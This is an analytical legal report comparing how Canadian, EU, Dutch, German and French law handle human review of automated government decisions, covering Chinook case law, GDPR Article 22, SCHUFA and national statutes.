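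In *Haghshenas* (2023), the applicant argued that IRCC had refused a work permit using Microsoft AI in the form of Chinook. Justice Brown found that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision. He agreed that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence", as quoted by the legal blog BC Injury Law, but held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. The ruling is weak evidence of how Chinook works, because nobody had explained the tool to the court. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence*, from an association of immigration lawyers, notes that the government also did not rebut the applicant's claims about it.

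IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) takes *Haghshenas* to mean that an officer's use of Chinook is irrelevant. In *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, Karas and Asadi (2026) read the case more narrowly. They argue that a general objection to the tool will fail, but that an applicant can still win by connecting Chinook to a specific error. The applicant in *Raja* (2023) could not do this because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything important. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond accepted that officers may use standard wording, but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical.

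*Mehrara* (2024) has the most detailed discussion of Chinook. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian who had run a production workshop until the pandemic, applied for a permit to study management in Canada. The officer refused the permit because she doubted that Mehrara would go home and could not see how the degree fitted her career. Mehrara and her son, whose visa application IRCC also refused, argued that Chinook had restricted the officer's freedom to decide. Courts normally presume that an official has considered all the evidence, but the applicants asked the court to drop this presumption whenever an officer uses Chinook. They also complained that material generated by Chinook was missing from the court's record.

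The Federal Court (2024) rejected all three arguments. Justice Battista found the claim about the officer's freedom speculative. The applicants had calculated how little time she had for their file, but the calculation relied on untested assumptions, and the government disputed it. Battista kept the presumption because officials would otherwise have to analyse every piece of evidence in writing. He also found that Chinook organises information without assessing it, so the court did not need the spreadsheet to review the refusal. Chinook can display warnings about suspicious trends, called risk indicators, but the file contained none, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were.

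Mehrara still won, because her study plan explained in detail how the degree would help her run a business and the officer had not given a reason for preferring her own view. Justice Battista ordered a new decision by a different officer. He also warned that IRCC's daily deletion of everything its processing tools generate "may not reflect best practice", and noted that the material could matter in another case, particularly one with risk indicators.

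Later rulings followed the same approach. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), the applicant argued that the officer must have relied on software because the decision was fast and her family members' refusals were so similar. The court replied that the family had submitted the same supporting documents. *Pjetracaj* (2025) concerned a visitor visa, and there was no evidence that the officer had used Chinook. The court added that using Chinook raises no issue of fairness or reasonableness without "clear evidence". Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* describes this standard as a significant burden on applicants.

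The court treats these decisions as the officers' own mainly because judges review them by comparing the officer's written reasons with the evidence. If the reasons ignore something important, the applicant can win without proving anything about the software, as Mehrara did. The weakness is that an officer could choose a plausible standard paragraph after barely reading the file, and the reasons would look adequate. The applicant would then need evidence of how the officer had worked, but IRCC deletes the Chinook spreadsheets and working notes every day. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on *Mehrara*, concludes that judicial review is a poor way to learn about government software and recommends access-to-information requests and changes to the law instead. This seems right, because a court that can correct bad reasons still can't tell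 whether officers as a group have enough time to read applications.

### Compliance across the government

In 2023, IRCC told Parliament that nobody had found the department or any employee in breach of the directive, and that it had received a perfect score on the relevant questions in the government's internal management review. The seven AIAs it had published by then were all rated Level II, even those for the fraud detection tool and for software that helps process refugee sponsorships, so the rule requiring a human to make the final decision applied to none of those systems. IRCC has since completed more AIAs, bringing the total to at least ten. The latest, for study permit extensions, appeared on the Open Government Portal in November 2025.

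The department also reads its obligations narrowly. It maintains that a tool needs an AIA only if it makes or recommends an administrative decision about a client, so it lists none as required for its study permit triage, which assigns applications to officers using rules that officers wrote. The government's scope guide is broader and includes triage when the software supplies the sorting criteria. The study permit rules arguably fall under the directive if they reflect officers' views about which applications are difficult, but IRCC is probably right if they only balance workloads.

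The government had reportedly published 18 AIAs as of April 2024, and it has published more since. The federal AI Register, first released in November 2025, lists 409 systems in 42 organisations. The two collections cover different things, so dividing 18 by 409 (about 4%) does not give a compliance rate.

The register lists AI systems of any kind, and 44% of them are still in development. Many are translation tools, chatbots or legal search engines that do not make decisions about members of the public and so need no AIA. The register also includes systems at the Canada Revenue Agency, which the directive does not cover. Three of IRCC's first seven AIAs are for systems that use no AI and so have no obvious place in an AI register. One AIA can also cover several tools, such as the visitor visa triage and the automatic eligibility approvals that go with it.

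The register is more useful as evidence of what departments choose to disclose about human review. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed how all 409 entries describe the technology, the administrative process around it and the judgment left to staff. They found that about 86% of the systems are for government employees, but that the entries rarely explain how staff should interpret the output, when they can depart from it or what training they get. For example, a Canada Border Services Agency search tool draws on 28 banks of personal information and flags travellers as high-risk, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review these flags.

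These findings cover only what departments disclose in the register. A department may train its staff well and not mention it there. The coding also involved interpretation, and the researchers did not calculate how often independent coders would agree. Still, someone flagged at the border can't tell from the register whether an officer has the information or authority to disregard the flag.

Das and colleagues also found few completed AIAs among the registered systems, and no entry under the name Chinook, although it may appear under a different description. They cite a separate count by Western University's Starling Centre, which found a publicly available government assessment for only about 12 of 303 automated government tools (4%). This suggests a real gap in compliance, but some of those tools may also fall outside the directive. To measure compliance properly, the government would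 have to list every system the directive covers, including those without AI, and link each one to its AIA.

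## GDPR Article 22 and the limit on solely automated decisions

Canadian departments score their automated systems to determine how much human involvement each one requires. The main test under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which has no such scale, is whether a person took any real part in a decision. Anyone affected can ask a regulator or a court to examine this.

The first paragraph of *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The rest of the article sets out three exceptions, their safeguards, and a stricter rule for sensitive data such as health records.

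The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. It comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts. The court held that Article 22(1) applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

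### The three conditions

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to cover a number such as a credit score. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took a similar approach in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the junior minister responsible for taxes. The AP counts as a decision any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual, including the choice to send a tax return to an official for checking. Dutch officials could easily miss this because the Dutch text of the GDPR uses the word *besluit*, which has a much narrower meaning in Dutch administrative law.

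Even very simple software can make a solely automated decision. Article 22 mentions profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their reliability, but it also covers a program that only compares an income with a threshold. The AP explains the difference with a rule that selects cases above a certain amount of money. The rule is profiling if the agency chose the amount because people above it tend to pose some risk, but not if a statutory rate begins at that amount, because then the program only applies the law to a known fact. Profiling that marks 1% of applications as risky also profiles the other 99% as low risk.

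Legal effects are usually easy to recognise because they change someone's legal position, as a fine, a permit or a tax assessment does, but similarly significant effects are harder to identify. Under the European data protection authorities' joint guidelines, revised in February 2018, an effect is significant if it could considerably change a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if it lasts a long time or, in the extreme case, if it leads to exclusion or discrimination.

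The AP applied these criteria to government checks. Answering a few extra questions about an application is normally not significant, and neither is a higher chance that an official will find a real mistake. An unannounced home visit that follows from the software's selection alone can be significant. So can a risk label that the system passes to other agencies, or one that repeatedly brings the same person under investigation. The AP relied partly on two April 2023 rulings by the Amsterdam court of appeal about Uber and Ola drivers, where automated profiling affected the drivers' income or could lead to the loss of their taxi licences.

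The AP also infers from those rulings that a decision in someone's favour can fall under Article 22, since the test is whether decisions of that type could significantly affect people. A system that only approves applications, like Canada's visa triage, would therefore not be exempt just because its decisions are favourable.

### A prohibition that nobody has to invoke

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 gives people a right to object to solely automated decisions or bans those decisions unless an exception applies. If it is a right to object, an agency may automate its decisions until someone asks it to stop. The wording supports this reading, since Article 22 grants a "right" and is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights. If it is a ban, an agency that automates without an exception breaks the law even if nobody complains. The exceptions support this reading, since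 one of them is the person's explicit consent, which an agency would hardly need if it could go ahead until the person objected.

In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which individuals do not need to invoke. This matters most to people who don't know that software decided their case. Suppose a housing office's program refuses 5,000 claims without any legal authorisation, and only 50 claimants object. If Article 22 were a right to object, the office would have to review 50 files. Because it is a prohibition, all 5,000 refusals breach it, and a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint.

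### The exceptions and their safeguards

An agency may make solely automated decisions under three exceptions, which the European Commission proposed to reword in November 2025.

| Exception | What it requires | Right to human intervention | Use by public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person | Guaranteed by Article 22(3) | Rare, because taxes and benefits rest on statute |
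| Authorising law | EU or national law permits the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the person | Absent from the article, but the CJEU requires it in the light of recital 71 | The usual route |
| Explicit consent | The person expressly agrees to the automated decision | Guaranteed by Article 22(3) | Doubtful, because someone who needs a benefit can hardly refuse |

For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22(3) also guarantees the right to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. It does not mention decisions authorised by law, for which Article 22(2)(b) requires only "suitable measures". On the text alone, people therefore have a weaker guarantee when a government program makes the decision under such a law than when a bank makes it under a contract.

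Recital 71 narrows the difference. Under it, automated decisions should "in any case" come with safeguards that include human intervention, a chance to express a view, an explanation of the decision and a way to challenge it. Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they have no binding force of their own and cannot override an article's wording.

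There is a decent argument that the recital cannot fill this gap, because the legislature listed only two of the three exceptions in the third paragraph and the omission looks deliberate. The CJEU nevertheless held in SCHUFA that the suitable measures in an authorising law must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to challenge the decision. It said this outside its formal answer, which concerned only whether a credit score is a decision, but the passage is clear enough that a national court would need a good reason to depart from it. The AP is slightly more cautious and thinks national legislatures have some room to design their own safeguards for public decisions, although public bodies should normally offer at least what companies must.

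A right to obtain human intervention is much weaker than a rule that an official must decide, because the agency may automate every decision and wait for people to ask for intervention. The Dutch student-finance agency's old arrangement worked this way and had the same weakness. Many European governments rely on this exception, and Germany and France have general laws that permit automated administrative decisions.

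Article 40 of the Dutch law implementing the GDPR lets public bodies automate decisions that do not rest on profiling, such as awarding child benefit, which requires little judgement from an official. But it leaves each body to choose its own safeguards. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) considers this invalid under EU law, because safeguards must be set in legislation so that they bind the public body, and a body that chooses its own is not bound. On this view, the automated decisions are lawful only if another statute provides the safeguards.

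In many cases the Dutch General Administrative Law Act can provide the safeguards Article 22 requires, since it requires reasons for every decision and allows an objection. It also normally lets people respond before an unfavourable decision, and software cannot take their response into account. Financial decisions are exempt from this requirement as long as the agency can fully undo the harm afterwards. Based on this condition, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) says the system should pass a case to an official first if the demand is surprisingly large, falls due soon and could force someone into an irreversible step, such as giving up their flat. For especially vulnerable groups, an agency may need to let people speak to a case handler before the decision.

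An agency that is authorised by law to automate a decision must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. Its processing must be fair, accurate and limited to what the purpose requires. It may use sensitive data, such as a disability claimant's medical records, in an automated decision only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and both cases require further safeguards.

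### SCHUFA and the score that decides

The SCHUFA case began when a lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA is a private company that estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

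The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges saw a gap in the law. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because SCHUFA had not told the bank how it worked. The judges asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision.

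The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score played a determining role. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, nobody disputed that software produced the scores or that refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers. The dispute was over whether the score counted as a decision before the bank had done anything. The CJEU ruled that it did, partly because companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another sign off on the decision.

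If a city's benefits office receives fraud scores from a separate agency and refuses nearly every claimant with a high score, the score is itself a decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA. The agency therefore needs an authorising law with suitable safeguards to produce it, even though an official signs each refusal. The position is a little less clear if the office calculates the score itself, because the CJEU was worried about people who could not get an explanation from anyone, and this office has the information to give one. But this should make little difference, because if its officials simply adopt the score, their own decisions are solely automated.

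The CJEU did not set a threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement alone does not show that officials rely on the score. Officials who refuse 95 of every 100 people the software flags may be following the score, or they may have studied every file and found that the software was usually right. The office could test this by having officials decide some of the same cases without seeing the score. If they refused only 60 out of 100, the score would be determining many of the outcomes.

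The judgment alarmed the Dutch government, whose tax and benefits services use automated selection widely. The AP advised that risk selection needs no special law if the software only picks out cases and an official meaningfully reviews each one before the selection has consequences. The agency using the software must also test its selection rules for discrimination, before and during use, and tell people that software selected them, normally no later than the final decision. The government restated the central condition in Tweede Kamer (2025), an answer to parliament about the tax, benefits and customs services.

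Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025) records that a member of parliament asked whether this arrangement was more lenient than the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment. It probably isn't if the officials examine the files, because the score then no longer determines the outcome. If they don't, the arrangement fails both the AP's own conditions and the CJEU's test.

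### When a person's involvement is real

Under the joint guidelines of the data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's results without any actual influence on them, the decision is still solely automated.

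The AP adds that the official must know how the selection rule works and how it affects the final decision. Otherwise she cannot judge whether the software should have selected this person. When a computer in effect decides who gets a home visit, and the official who makes the visit doesn't know how the rule works, the AP treats the decision as solely automated. This standard is hard to meet with complicated models. The AP would bar selection rules whose criteria nobody can properly check, such as the weights in a neural network, because the person selected could not defend herself in court.

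The AP published its newest guidance in July 2025, after a public consultation. The consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on the joint guidelines, research and the few court decisions available, and the AP discussed it with other European regulators. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the final version as examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance, for organisations that want human intervention to be more than symbolic.

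According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. This requirement is especially useful because an official who sees only the data the software used will tend to repeat its mistakes.

To check whether review works, the AP's draft also proposed monitoring how often reviewers reject the software's output and planting errors to see whether they notice, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025). Planted errors are the better evidence, because a low rejection rate could mean that the software is good, while a reviewer who passes an obvious mistake probably isn't reading the output.

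The EDPS recommends similar tests in its 2026 checklist. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, it recommends that more than one person review the case independently, with a formal procedure for settling disagreements. It also suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable ones. IRCC's quality check on its visa triage would not meet the suggestion to include both, because it covers only favourable outcomes.

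None of this guidance is law. The EDPS offers no legal interpretation in its 2025 paper and describes the 2026 checklist as a tool for self-assessment, not for formal compliance testing. Its advice that agencies presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations is about design, and a court might still find that the staff made the decisions. But an agency that ignored all of the guidance would struggle to prove that its officials had a real influence. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, the organisation processing the data must be able to show that it does so lawfully. In principle, this puts the person affected in a better starting position than the applicant in the Canadian cases on Chinook, where the Federal Court wanted "clear evidence" from the applicant.

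### Sorting tax returns

The AP's advice concerned an existing process at the Dutch tax administration, which runs every income tax return through a set of selection rules. One rule might, for example, select returns from first-time home owners because they are thought to make mistakes often. If no rule applies, the return goes through a "green lane" and the software issues the assessment. Otherwise, an official may check the return by hand.

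The AP distinguishes two decisions in the green lane. The first, to leave a return alone, is based on profiling but has no significant effect, because the taxpayer gets the assessment that follows from her own return. The second is the assessment itself, which has a legal effect. It uses figures from the taxpayer, her employer or her bank, and the profile doesn't change them, so the tax administration may automate the assessment under the Dutch exception for decisions without profiling.

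This argument is mostly persuasive, but it is weaker for a taxpayer who forgot to claim a deduction, because she loses money when the software leaves her return alone. The AP partly addresses this by expecting automated systems to check for mistakes that hurt the citizen as well as those that hurt the state. Those checks would be expensive, and an agency that builds selection rules to protect revenue has little reason to look for mistakes that hurt citizens.

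When software selects a tax return for review, the official has to check whether the assumption behind the selection rule holds for that taxpayer. For example, a rule might assume that first-time home owners make mistakes in the mortgage section, but a particular owner may have filled it in perfectly. If the official checks this properly, the resulting assessment is outside Article 22, even if the official also finds an unrelated mistake and raises the tax bill.

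The selection can still have effects apart from the bill. The AP regards a later assessment, extra questions and even a full audit of a business's books as tolerable. It is more concerned that selection in one year could lead to selection in the next, with a complete check each time. Some people would then face a much higher risk of corrections and investigations for years, and the combined effect may be significant enough to bring the selection under the prohibition. In that case, the tax administration should change its rules. The AP did not investigate how officials handle selected returns in practice, so its conclusion depends on its assumption that they review them.

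### The explanation a person can demand

A person can hardly contest a decision, or find out whether an official influenced it, without knowing how the software reached its result. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to solely automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU (2025) explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient.

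The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the person assessed to understand and challenge the decision. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* adds that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending a formula or an algorithm isn't enough, because few people could make sense of it. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

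A housing office could meet this standard in two sentences by telling a claimant that the program used an annual income of €31,000 and would have approved her at €24,000. If €31,000 was last year's salary, she can see the mistake and knows which document to send.

SCHUFA refused to give OQ the details of its scoring because they were trade secrets. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A public body that buys its software should therefore make sure the contract lets it obtain this information from the supplier.

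The AP has since drafted its own guidelines on the subject. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* reports that they distinguish specific explanations from general ones, which describe the decision-making process and all the categories of data it may use. A claimant who wants to correct an error mostly needs a specific explanation.

Article 15 of the GDPR guarantees an explanation of an agency's software "at least" for solely automated decisions, so an agency that adds a meaningful human reviewer may owe a less detailed one, even though the software may still have shaped the reviewer's opinion. Administrative law has to require the rest of the explanation, as it does in the Netherlands, where the AP expects an agency that used risk selection to say so in its reasons for the decision.

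Both CJEU cases concern private credit scoring. So does an Austrian dispute between a consumer group and an online retailer, which had reached the court by November 2025 (Westphal, 2025, *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring*). Public bodies have to work out their duties from these cases by analogy. The analogy is good for the meaning of "decision", which is the same for public and private bodies. It is weaker for safeguards, because a public body usually acts under an authorising law and already owes people reasons and a way to appeal.

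### Police and criminal justice

The GDPR does not apply when police, prosecutors or prison services process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes or to carry out sentences. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers this work instead, and the AP describes Article 11 of the directive as a comparable prohibition. Under that article, member states must ban solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises such decisions.

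Unlike GDPR Article 22, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive has no exception for contract or consent, which makes sense because nobody freely agrees to an automated decision about their custody. It also requires any authorising law to include at least the right to obtain human intervention, a safeguard that depends on a recital under the GDPR. It bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or religion. However, it covers legal effects only if they are adverse, and because it is part of a directive, people mostly rely on the national laws that implement it.

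Whether an officer's involvement is real matters just as much here. If custody officers follow a reoffending score in almost every case, as some observers feared would happen in Durham, the score arguably becomes the decision. The CJEU interpreted only the GDPR in SCHUFA, but the two prohibitions are worded so similarly that officers probably could not avoid Article 11 by signing whatever the software recommends.

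### What an affected person can do

The quickest remedy is to ask the agency for human intervention or, where national law allows it, to file an administrative objection. A claimant who doesn't know whether software decided her case can first make an access request, since the agency must tell her whether it used solely automated decision-making and how it worked.

If that fails, she can complain to the data protection authority, which costs her little and may lead to an investigation of the whole system. She can also challenge the authority's decision in court. SCHUFA argued that judges should check only whether the authority had handled the complaint properly, but the CJEU held that they must review the decision in full. Without full review, an authority that misunderstood Article 22 could have closed the case permanently.

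She can also sue the agency directly without giving up her complaint to the regulator. In June 2026 the CJEU ruled that a regulator may not reject a complaint solely because a court case is pending, as Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling* reports. The GDPR entitles her to compensation if she shows that the breach caused her damage. Regulators can fine companies heavily for breaching Article 22, but each member state decides whether regulators may fine public bodies.

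These remedies are slow. OQ complained in October 2018, the Hesse commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. Even then, the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether a German statute authorised the scoring. A family that needs a housing benefit can't wait five years, so an ordinary appeal on the facts will often help them more than Article 22.

Winning under Article 22 doesn't entitle a claimant to the benefit. An official may examine her file and lawfully refuse her again.

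## German and French laws that allow automated administrative decisions

Germany and France have both used Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR, the exception for decisions authorised by law, to automate government decisions. German law generally bars software from deciding alone where the law leaves the authority a choice. French law lets software make such decisions if the authority can explain how the software reached them and an official handles any appeal.

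### Section 35a and the limit at discretion

In German law, an administrative act is an authority's binding decision in an individual case, such as a building permit or a fee notice. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows software to issue such an act without human involvement if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. According to the administrative law scholars Ludwigs and Velling, the section dates from 1 January 2017, more than a year before the GDPR began to apply.

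Discretion arises once the authority knows the facts, as when a statute says a city "may" close a restaurant that breaks hygiene rules. A margin of assessment concerns whether the case meets the legal conditions. Examiners who mark a law exam have such a margin, because a court will check their procedure and reasoning but won't replace their mark with its own.

Section 35a does not itself authorize automated decisions, so an authority needs permission from another legal provision. For the broadcasting fee, a flat monthly charge that most German households owe, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* provides that the regional broadcasters may automate their fee notices where they have no discretion or margin of assessment. In Germany, the permission can also come from a ministry's regulation, whereas Poland's Constitutional Tribunal required a statute for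 jobseeker profiling.

The exclusion of discretionary decisions is narrower than it looks, because many vague legal terms leave no margin of assessment in the German sense. For example, a broadcaster must exempt a household from the fee in a case of particular hardship, and deciding whether a student's low income qualifies takes judgment. But German courts usually review such terms in full, as if they had one right answer. A program could therefore decide who suffers hardship under the wording of section 35a, if a provision permitted it. The test depends on how closely a court would review the decision, which is a poor measure of how much judgment the decision needs.

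A separate duty partly makes up for this. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2021) adopted a section 35a for the state's own authorities and also required them to consider any relevant facts a person supplies that the automated process would miss. The federal act contains the same rule. An authority can hardly comply without some way of passing unusual cases to an official.

German law also relaxes some procedural protections for automated decisions. Ludwigs and Velling describe how the procedure act loosens the duties to hear the person first and to give reasons when an authority uses automatic equipment. A household may therefore receive a decision without an explanation or a prior chance to comment. It can normally file an objection, which an official then considers, but some German states have abolished objections for many kinds of decision, leaving court as the only remedy. The legality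 of this is doubtful after SCHUFA, in which the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must include a right to human intervention. Article 22(3) describes that right as intervention by the organisation that made the decision, so review by a judge arguably doesn't satisfy it.

### Tax returns and the free-text field

In Germany, full automation matters most in tax. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, in the text published by Haufe, tax offices may assess, correct and cancel taxes entirely by computer, using the information they already hold and what the taxpayer has declared, as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The workload makes automation attractive. Kube (2021) notes in *Steuer 4.0* that officials often had less than 20 minutes to check an employee's return.

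The Fiscal Code lets taxpayers give a reason for an official to handle their return. Under section 150(7), any return that could lead to a fully automated assessment must have a field for information that the taxpayer thinks an official should deal with. Suppose a nurse rents a second flat near her hospital and claims the cost. The form has a box for the rent but none for why she needs the flat, which is that she still looks after her father in another city. If she explains this in the free-text field, her entry legally counts as a reason for human handling, and an official has to deal with it.

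In *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld*, Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys present the free-text field as an exception to the 2016 tax reform's aim of having officials check returns only for a special reason. It is a rather good exception, because an official looks at the nurse's return before the decision, and she doesn't have to prove that the software made a mistake or wait for a bill she can't pay. In the Dutch tax process, by contrast, the selection rules mostly determine which returns an official sees.

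The field is less useful to people who don't know that anything is wrong. If an employer sends the tax office the wrong salary figure, the employee may not notice and so may leave the field blank. Filling it in guarantees that an official will handle the case, but the official may spend little time on it.

Tax offices also use risk management systems, which pick out returns for officials to check. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code requires these systems to send a sufficient number of randomly chosen cases to officials for a full check. Officials must also be able to select cases themselves, and the authorities must regularly review whether the systems work. The random sample is especially valuable because it can reveal errors in either direction, which IRCC's quality check on Canadian visitor visas cannot do.

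German law bars tax authorities from publishing details of their risk management systems if doing so could endanger the equal and lawful collection of tax. This helps prevent abuse, since a taxpayer who knew that the software ignored expense claims below €500 could falsely claim €499. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the rules single out some groups unfairly.

### What Germany plans to change

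In its October 2025 plan for modernising the federal administration, *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung (Bund)*, the German government promised to revise the Administrative Procedure Act to make AI easier to use. The revision would include a legal basis for fully automated administrative acts. Section 35a of the Act already allows these with a specific permission, so the government probably has a more general permission in mind. The plan doesn't specify whether the ban on automating discretionary decisions would remain, which is the most important question for human review.

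Parliament has since amended the act but left section 35a unchanged. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (Bundesregierung, 2026), covered many laws, and its changes to this act mainly concerned how developers inform the public about large projects. The version that the Bundestag passed on 21 May 2026, *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), added rules on electronic communication.

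A further bill was due to go to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026, according to the Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026). One aim of the bill is to make deemed approval the normal rule, so that an applicant gets a permit automatically if the authority misses its deadline. Neither an official nor software then decides the application. Like Canada's automated visa approvals, deemed approval can only favour the applicant, although it may disadvantage neighbours who object to a project.

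The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), a draft law from the interior ministry dated 25 June, would let migration offices train AI systems on applicants' data. If an official has well-founded doubts about an important statement in an asylum or residence application, software could also compare the statement with public information from the internet. The authority would always have to assess the result manually. Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundeskabinett* (2026) reported on 29 July that the cabinet had backed the use of AI in asylum cases, with a person making the final decision.

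In its introduction to the draft, the ministry gives staff full responsibility for examining and deciding each case, and says that automated processes will not shape decisions in a binding way. This assurance is limited, because advice can determine an outcome without being binding, as the credit score did in SCHUFA. The draft's provisions require a manual assessment only for the internet comparison and set no minimum time for it. An official with 30 files to review could confirm each warning in a minute and still comply. For now, section 35a offers an extra safeguard, because software can't issue a refusal alone unless a provision permits it.

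### The French conditions

France's Data Protection Act of 1978 long prohibited decisions based solely on software that profiled people. A 2018 amendment, adopted to fit the GDPR, allowed public authorities to make solely automated individual decisions. The rule was originally in Article 10 and moved to Article 47 in 2019. It doesn't limit automation to decisions where the authority has no discretion, and authorities don't need separate permission for each type of decision, but they must meet conditions on data, disclosure, control and appeals.

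The software may not process sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. The decision must state explicitly that it is based on algorithmic processing, and since July 2020 a solely automated decision without this notice has been void. If the person affected asks, the authority must explain how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and any weights it applied to the person's case, and the operations it performed. Because this disclosure duty comes from the general code on relations between the public and the administration, it also covers decisions in which an official took part.

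Finally, no French authority may decide an administrative appeal solely by automated processing. People can make such an appeal before they go to court, by asking the authority that made the decision, or its superior, to reconsider. A woman whose housing benefit is too low can therefore have an official look at her case without having to show that the software was faulty.

This appeal right has a serious gap, because French law normally treats an administrative appeal as rejected if the authority doesn't answer within two months. If the housing office ignores the woman's letter, her appeal fails without anyone having read it. The office could argue that it hasn't breached the bar on automated appeal decisions, because no software rejected her appeal. She can then go to court, but few people will do that over €60 a month. Requiring authorities to answer in writing would make the guarantee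 much stronger.

French law is stricter for courts than for the administration. When a decision involves assessing someone's behaviour, a court may not base it on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of their personality. This applies even when a judge makes the final decision, so a judge could not base a sentence on a reoffending score.

### The Constitutional Council and algorithms that revise their own rules

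On 16 May 2018, Bruno Retailleau and other senators referred the data protection bill to the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews French bills before they become law. The Council ruled on it in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). The senators argued that an authority that let an algorithm decide would give up its own power to assess individual cases. They were particularly worried about self-learning algorithms. If software could change the rules it applied, they argued, the authority would no longer know which rules had produced a decision, and the software would in effect be making regulations, a power that the constitution gives mainly to the prime minister.

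The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the bill's provision on automated administrative decisions, but only after interpreting it fairly strictly. It first rejected the claim that authorities would give up their powers to software, since people wrote the rules. In its view, the bill only let an authority use an algorithm to assess someone's situation under rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance. The authority still needed a legal basis for each decision and could apply only the rules in force.

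The Council found that the disclosure duty implied a limit the bill didn't spell out. Public bodies may withhold some information to protect interests such as national security or the investigation of offences. But if an authority can't explain how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision on that algorithm alone, and a person has to take part. The other safeguards the Council relied on were the right of appeal, the ban on sensitive data, and the courts' ability to demand the algorithm's characteristics.

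Its reasoning about self-learning algorithms follows from the duty to explain. The authority must be able to explain to a person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the processing worked in her case. It can do this only if it controls the algorithm and any changes to it, so it may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

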